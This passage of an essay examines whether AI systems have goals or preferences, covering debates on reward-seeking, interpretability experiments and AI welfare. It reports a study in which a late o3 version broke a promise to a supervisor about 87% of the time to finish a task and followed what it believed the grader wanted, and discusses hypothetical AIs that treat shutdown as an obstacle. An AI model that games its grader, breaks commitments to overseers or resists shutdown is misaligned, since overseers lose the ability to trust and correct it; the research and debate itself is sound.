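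Some learning methods are guaranteed to find the behaviour that earns the most reward, but only if they explore enough. A robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself, so Turner thinks we can learn little about real systems from such theorems. Turner later limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which directly adjust a network's tendencies to act. The essay applies less to systems like the planning courier, which choose by an explicit formula.

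The researcher Paul Christiano replied in the essay's comments that once a system understands the world well enough, "do what I expect to be rewarded" will tend to earn more reward than "complete the task", so training will tend to select it. Suppose a program scores a courier's soup deliveries from a photograph of the bowl, and in 5 deliveries out of 100 the courier spills some soup but could wipe the bowl before the photograph. A courier that aims only to avoid spilling scores well 95 times, while one that aims for a good photograph can score well all 100 times. Each of those five deliveries pushes training towards the second aim.

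Steven Byrnes, who compared the learning procedure to a little demon editing an agent's desires, partly defended Turner in the same discussion. If task completion and reward go together in the first examples, the network may come to want task completion and then avoid experiences that would change that desire. Other features of the training method may also favour an aim that earns slightly less reward.

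Turner is right that reward can shape a system without becoming its goal. Christiano is also right that when the scoring method is flawed, training can favor systems that aim at the score. Neither argument shows which aim a particular network will acquire, so we have to examine the trained networks themselves.

### Editing a goal's location

Ulisse Mini and colleagues, Turner among them, tried this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They studied a network trained to guide a simulated mouse to cheese that was always in or near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

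The researchers found eleven channels, or grids of internal numbers laid out like a map of the maze, that tracked the cheese's location. This showed only that the information was present. But when they edited the channels to indicate another location, they could often send the mouse there, even though the cheese hadn't moved. The mouse still had to find its way through the corridors, so the edit had changed its destination without impairing its ability to navigate.

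Their control was only partial. The network represented the location redundantly, and its tendency to move toward the corner could interfere with steering it to the edited target. Still, this is better evidence of a goal representation than decoding could provide, because one change to the network redirected a series of moves.

A mouse can head for a place without representing the route in advance. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas Bush and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence of plans in a network that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The designers gave the network neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure.

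Bush and colleagues used the network's internal activity to predict, well in advance, where the player would go and which way it would push the boxes. Changing that activity to represent a different plan influenced what the player did. The network also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving, as one would expect if it used that time to plan.

The label "model-free" therefore describes how a network was trained, and the finished network may still predict and plan. Patrick Butlin's distinction between learners that store values and learners that look ahead has to apply to what the network does, whatever its training method is called. But having a plan isn't the same as having an objective. The experiment showed that representations of future pushes influenced the network's moves. To show that the network also represented solved puzzles as better than unsolved ones,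 someone would have to change that evaluation and find that the network's plans changed as a result.

### A map in a language model

Large language models are far more complicated inside than these game players. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model, as it moved through small grids of walls and open squares. The model received the whole grid as text, with an instruction to reach a goal square, and chose one step at a time.

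They trained separate programs, called probes, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The better kind of probe was correct about 70% of the time. It recognized the goal square in 83 to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too. The decoded map therefore only roughly matched the text.

In grids with few walls, 88% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the real grid had matched the decoded map. In the most maze-like grids, the figure was 37%. Many wrong moves may therefore have come from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

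Arghal and colleagues could also decode some of the model's upcoming moves. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, a probe predicted all of the next four moves correctly 13% of the time, compared with about 0.4% for random guesses among four directions. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the probe's accuracy rose from 40% to 54% on the next move but fell from 13% to 9% on the next four.

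They did not test whether changing the map or the plan would change the model's moves, and they leave causal links to future work. That test matters because the instruction and the grid were both in the model's input, so we would expect traces of the goal's location in its activity even if it chose its moves in some other way. A powerful probe may also put some of those traces together itself.

A model can also represent where the goal is without aiming to get there. In another of the paper's experiments, the grid contained a useless key, and 75% of the model's wrong moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with goals, perhaps from descriptions of games. Using a probe to find the key's location in the model's activity would not show whether the model was trying to collect the key or avoid it. An experimenter could test for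 the aim by editing the represented location of the goal, as Mini and colleagues did, and checking whether the model then took a sensible route to the new square.

### Siding with the grader

A language model can also represent the grader, the process that scores it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to do what they think the grader rewards. They used several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

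They took two copies of each version and trained them on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned, for example, that the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership wants single ones. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking was

grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader wants them − rate when leadership wants them

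If a model ignores both parties, the gap should be about zero. If it follows the grader, the gap should be large and positive.

The two parties' wishes must conflict for the test to show which one the model is trying to please. In an earlier attempt, the documents described the wishes of only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code, concluded that the leadership must want it too, and adopted it. Similarly, if the documents had described only the grader's wishes, a model could have followed them to please someone else.

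The grader gap grew during o3's training on average across 14 coding tests, though the growth was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. Gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents about what anyone wanted.

The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), tests a choice with more at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool, but needed it to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty while leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

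| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it learned from any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards cheating did not make it dishonest. It became much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though leadership in that case wanted the task finished.

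To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please the grader, users or leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. On three other tests, the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained another model in a way that taught it to cheat on programming tests. In that model, the method measured a rise in the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points.

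This is good evidence that training can make a model's choices depend on what it believes the grader wants. It comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. But those problems don't easily explain why the late version responded much more strongly than the early one.

The result weakens Turner's case against expecting reward-seeking, but not the point that reward needn't become a goal, because the early version was fairly insensitive to the grader even though reward had already shaped it. Turner had also allowed that training a model on many different tasks, as o3 was, might strengthen thoughts about reward, because reward is what the tasks have in common. Turner also admitted not having analysed models that, like o3, learn from text before reinforcement learning.

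A model that follows the grader may not want reward for its own sake. It might seek approval to avoid modification or to gain influence later, and Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't separate these motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself. Turner's definition suggests a stricter test, in which the model would choose between getting reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without getting reward.

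Some evidence also comes from inside a model. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found a representation of the grader in its model Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's activity to counter this representation, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. The representation therefore influenced what the model did, but it could have been a belief about what the grader checks, which the model used to pursue some other aim.

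### What would settle the question?

An engineer could look for a part of the trained courier's network that determines how much the risk of a spill counts against a route. Suppose the engineer expects increasing activity there to have the same effect as raising the penalty in the designers' formula from 0.2 to 0.7 per percentage point. Long would then be the best route and Short the worst, so the courier should take Long whenever it is open, and Medium when only Short and Medium are open.

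That result alone wouldn't be enough, because a network that stored only a tendency to take each route would make the same choices if the engineer had accidentally made its tendency to take Long the strongest. The engineer should therefore leave the edit in place and tell the courier that the risk on Medium has fallen to 1%. Under the edited formula, Medium would then score −6.7 and Long −9, making Medium the best route again, but a stored tendency to take Long would stay the same.

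If the courier switched back to Medium and kept making the right choices with other new figures, it would be very hard to deny that it had an objective about delay and risk. The engineer would have changed the courier's goal, and the courier would have used the same knowledge of the routes to pursue the new one. The case would be stronger if equally large changes elsewhere in the network didn't have the same effect.

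Showing that a system has no objective is harder. A failed search proves little, because the network might represent delay and risk in a form that the engineer's probes can't read, or in several places, as the maze-solving network did with the cheese. A failed edit may only mean that the network used another copy of the information.

Better evidence would be an account of how the system actually chooses. We have one for the table courier, which only looks up its routes. For the trained courier, the engineer might find that the network detects which routes are open and that this directly activates a stored tendency to take each one. If changing those tendencies altered its choices as expected, while new figures for delay and risk made no difference, the designers' objective would have guided the courier's training without becoming part of the courier.

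## Must one meaning of preference serve prediction, explanation and ethics?

Suppose engineers learn exactly how each courier chooses its route. An economist could still say that all three prefer Medium, while Smithies could say that none does, because none takes pleasure in the thought of a safe delivery. They might agree on every fact about the machines. One of them may be wrong about what preference is, or they may both be right and using the word for two different things.

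### Can economists leave the word undefined?

Economists may not have to choose between definitions of preference. In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner (2018) argues that economics doesn't need an explicit definition like Daniel Hausman's, which treats preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations. In Angner's view, economic theory can define the word implicitly, so that a preference is whatever fits the axioms and plays the role economists give it in predicting choices. He grants that Hausman's account is still a useful model of the theory.

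Hausman replies that economists who leave the word undefined tend to misdescribe their own work. Some mistakenly equate preferring something with choosing it, and others with benefiting from it. Abigail may prefer that the Republicans win the Senate while knowing that the result won't affect her interests. And if preferences were only choices, we couldn't use her vote in the last election to predict how she'll vote between two new candidates. Her past vote helps us predict the next one only because it is evidence of which policies and personalities she prefers.

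However, Hausman admits that economists' mistaken remarks about preference have had little effect on how they do economics. This suggests Angner is largely right as long as economists only want to predict behaviour. A missing definition does more harm when they advise governments on what would be good for people.

### Jill's promise

Welfare economists have often argued that because people choose what they most prefer, and getting what they prefer makes them better off, their choices show what makes them better off. Fanciullo argues in *On Sense and Preference* that this reasoning conflates two senses of "preference".

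In Hausman's example, Jill would love some wine with her dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband that she would stay sober. She prefers water in the behavioural sense of preference, which covers everything that motivates her, but wine in the genuine sense, which covers only what attracts or repels her. Someone who dreads the dentist but keeps the appointment has a behavioural preference for going and a genuine preference for staying at home.

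By definition, people always choose what they most prefer in the behavioural sense, but they often act against their genuine preferences. Getting what they prefer plausibly benefits them if the preference is genuine, but it needn't if the preference is only behavioural. The economists' argument that people benefit from getting what they choose therefore fails whichever sense of "prefer" we use throughout.

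Fanciullo supports this with the example of someone who would rather be tortured for ten minutes than for twenty, even though ten minutes of torture clearly doesn't benefit them. The example is not ideal, because preferences are comparative and ten minutes is at least better than twenty. A more convincing case is a person who chooses to suffer harm in a friend's place. Some economists try to avoid such problems by counting only the preferences people would have if they were perfectly rational, but a perfectly rational person might make the same sacrifice.

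The distinction affects what economists should measure. If welfare depends on genuine preferences, purchase records are poor evidence of welfare, and surveys are only somewhat better because people often misjudge their own feelings. Fanciullo tentatively suggests that economists instead measure people's opportunities for things that usually satisfy genuine preferences, such as health, work, hobbies and company.

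### Wanting as persistence

For prediction, it may be enough to know what a system keeps bringing about. In 2023, when AI systems still did badly at long projects, Nate Soares argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that they would start to act as if they wanted things as they improved. In Soares's sense, a system wants an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. If a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in, we might well start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it.

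Soares argues that long projects run into surprises that no one can plan for. A system that took up a new target after every surprise would rarely finish anything, so one that reliably finishes must keep returning to the same target. Soares adds that this target may not be the one the designers intended, and that a system skilled at getting around obstacles may treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

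*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports experiments that gave AI agents simple tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a collection of software problems. The correlation fits Soares's claim, but more capable models probably do better on both tests, so it doesn't show that long projects require anything like wanting.

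Paul Christiano objected that a system can be very good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X. It might answer the same question about Y equally well. Suppose a simple program repeatedly asks a language model how to raise a shop's profits and carries out each answer. Together, the program and the model may pursue profit for years despite setbacks, although the model only answers the latest question. Similarly, a company can carry out a ten-year plan with employees who think only about this week's work.

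Some of Soares's defenders answered that such a combination wants whatever people have told it to pursue. That is a reasonable use of the word, but wanting in this sense is much less alarming, because the owner can redirect the combination by changing the question. Christiano objected that arguments about AI risk go from "the whole system pursues a goal" to "the system will resist correction" without justifying the step. A chess program, for example, can overcome almost any move its opponent makes, but it does nothing if the opponent tips over the board.

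We therefore can't predict much just from the statement that an AI system wants something. We also need to know whether the statement is about the model or the larger system around it, which obstacles the AI would try to overcome, and what else it wants. A reviewer of Soares's essay later pointed out that an AI could want to complete a long project but also want to act with integrity, and that the desire for integrity could win when the two conflicted.

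### What a preference explains

A choice rule can predict what someone will do without explaining it. The same rule fits Tony and Vincent, who go to the same pizzeria. But Tony goes there because he falsely believes that Pizza Vesuvio, which he prefers, is closed. This explains why only he will change restaurants when he learns that it is open.

Saying that a rat was pressing a lever for the food explains why it stops once the food is spoiled, while a rat that presses out of habit carries on. This explanation requires the first rat's behaviour to depend on what the food is worth to it, but doesn't require the rat to have feelings.

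Even so, the preferences that economists use for prediction may be the wrong ones for explanation. Thoma (2023), in *Reply to Hausman*, argues that the best explanations of a choice will mostly involve mental states that concern only particular aspects of the options. In Jill's case, her promise tells us much more than the fact that, all things considered, she preferred water. Her liking for wine also helps explain her behavior, although she didn't act on it, because it accounts for why she keeps noticing the corkscrew and what she would have drunk if she had made no promise.

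Similarly, the total score is enough to predict that the planning courier will take Medium. To explain the choice, an engineer would mention that Medium takes only two minutes longer than Short and is much less likely to cause a spill. Hausman could accept this, since he thinks preferences among actions depend on preferences among their consequences. An all-in ranking and the separate considerations behind it can both be real, and which we should cite depends on what we want to find out.

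### From desire to welfare

Whether a machine has desires can matter a great deal in ethics because, according to one popular theory of welfare, a life goes well to the extent that the desires of the one living it are satisfied. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini combine this theory with their argument that language agents, such as the party planner in Smallville, have desires according to most leading theories. They add that anything that can benefit in this way has welfare. If all this is right, some AI systems can be harmed, and it would be wrong to harm them without a compensating benefit. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't claim to have proved this, but they think it likely enough to call for great caution.

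Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that a being need not be conscious for its satisfied desires to be good for it, though many people would reply that only conscious beings have welfare. They argue that someone's life can apparently improve during dreamless sleep, if something they want comes about. They also imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but experiences nothing. Giving it a single unchanging experience, of a plain white field, would hardly make its satisfied desires start to matter.

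The white field is a good objection to the idea that any experience is enough, but a weaker one to the idea that a being must be able to feel good or bad about what happens to it. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit replies to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that we should still treat sentience, the capacity for such feelings, as a requirement.

### A program that wants to print primes

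In a debate about the moral importance of desires, one objector described a short program that we can interpret as wanting to print as many different prime numbers as it can and no other numbers. If every satisfied desire is good for whatever has it, we have a moral reason not to switch this program off. The reason might be very weak, but programs are easy to copy. If each copy's desire counted for only a millionth as much as a person's, and a computer virus made a trillion copies, their desires would together count for as much as those of a million people, and deleting the virus could be a moral catastrophe.

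Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have a way to avoid this conclusion. They doubt that even earthworms have beliefs and desires, because there are probably simpler explanations of what earthworms do, and the same is surely true of this program. (Their marionette condition doesn't exclude it, since nobody has to decide which prime comes next.)

But a more capable program could rent computers, make long-term plans and talk people out of switching it off, all to print more primes. It would be hard to predict without mentioning its goal, it would adapt to new obstacles, and it could contain a clear representation of that goal. It would have desires by most standards that don't involve feeling. Yet stopping the printing wouldn't obviously be any worse for this program than for the simpler one.

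The philosopher Chris Heathwood would say it matters whether the program is genuinely attracted to printing primes or merely disposed to print them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent might be genuinely attracted to an action if it chose the action by reasoning towards its basic goals, and not through something like compulsion or habit. This reading seems too generous, because Heathwood had in mind something closer to enthusiasm. The capable prime-printer would easily qualify under it, and even the planning courier might, since it works out every choice from its formula.

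If genuine desire requires conscious experience, a machine could have many desires without welfare. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* raises this possibility, although neither of the two theories it proposes has that result.

### Enthusiasm without consciousness

In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen (2024) defends an intermediate position. Suppose you leave the last slice of pizza because you don't want to be the person who takes it. You do what you most want in the behavioural sense, but you still sacrifice something for good manners. Mogensen concludes that satisfying a desire benefits someone only if the desire involves positive affect, such as joy or excitement, or at least a disposition to feel it. This condition excludes corporations, which arguably have goals, though few people feel sympathy for them.

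Mogensen thinks affect need not be conscious. Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman showed people happy, neutral or angry faces that they didn't consciously notice. The faces influenced how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty people poured and drank, but not how they said they felt. If this was an unconscious emotional reaction, a being without consciousness might be able to have the kind of desire that matters.

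That goes well beyond the evidence. The people in the experiment were conscious, and some critics suspect that their feelings did change, but too slightly or briefly for them to notice. Even if the reactions were unconscious, they might depend on processes found only in conscious creatures.

Mogensen also discusses a story by the philosopher Shelly Kagan about a planet of robots that make art, form friendships and raise families, but have no experiences. A scientist is about to cut open a small robot when its mother begs him to stop. Kagan thinks it would plainly be wrong to go on, because the robots are agents with preferences about their own lives. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong but doubts the explanation, since corporations are agents in this sense too and breaking one up doesn't horrify us. Our horror seems to come from the mother's distress. As Mogensen concedes, we may be unable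 to picture such distress without imagining that she feels it, so our reaction is weak evidence about beings that feel nothing.

These conditions are much stricter than those of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. Storing a sentence about a party doesn't by itself make a language agent enthusiastic about it. Many theories of emotion also require a creature to sense changes in its own body, such as a racing heart. If they are right, a language model with no body or anything like one to monitor would lack the relevant desires even if it were conscious. But Mogensen worries that these theories may describe only how emotions work in living things.

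### Does the dispute disappear?

A pluralist would say we should use whichever sense of "preference" suits our purpose. This resolves the disagreement between the economist and Smithies. The planning courier prefers Medium in the sense a dispatcher needs, but not in the sense that involves pleasure.

Distinguishing several meanings of preference doesn't resolve every disagreement, because some of the theories are rival accounts of the same thing. Schroeder and Pober both try to identify the state in Homer's brain that counts as his desire for a Milky Way. If we called one state "desire₁" and the other "desire₂", we still wouldn't know which of them makes him unwrap the bar.

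The senses are also hard to keep apart in practice. If a company reports that its model "prefers" to go on running, readers will wonder whether switching it off would be unkind. The company may mean only that the model usually picks that answer when offered a choice. Welfare economists made a similar mistake about people, even though they knew that people have feelings.

The pluralist could insist that everyone say which sense of "preference" they mean. We would then describe the prime-printer as having a behavioural preference, but we would still have to decide whether frustrating that preference harms it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Veit and Mogensen disagree about what makes frustrated desires bad for whoever has them, and they can't settle this by agreeing on definitions.

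Ethics may even need more than one sense of preference. Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing can benefit or harm it. The Vulcan who gave up gardening for number theory feels no emotion about either, so on Mogensen's account of desire, doing number theory may not benefit her by satisfying a desire. But if she is autonomous, we may still owe it to her not to interfere. Her ranking would then matter morally because it is her own decision, whether or not acting on it benefits her.

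*Desire homuncularism* offers a more unified account, in which both an AI's moral standing and the danger it may pose depend on whether its desires are made up of simpler ones. Soares's argument gives us a reason to doubt that one property settles both questions. If the capable prime-printer kept finding ways around everyone who tried to stop it, it would be dangerous even if no part of it cared about anything. People would have good reason to shut it down, but they might still not know whether doing so wronged it.
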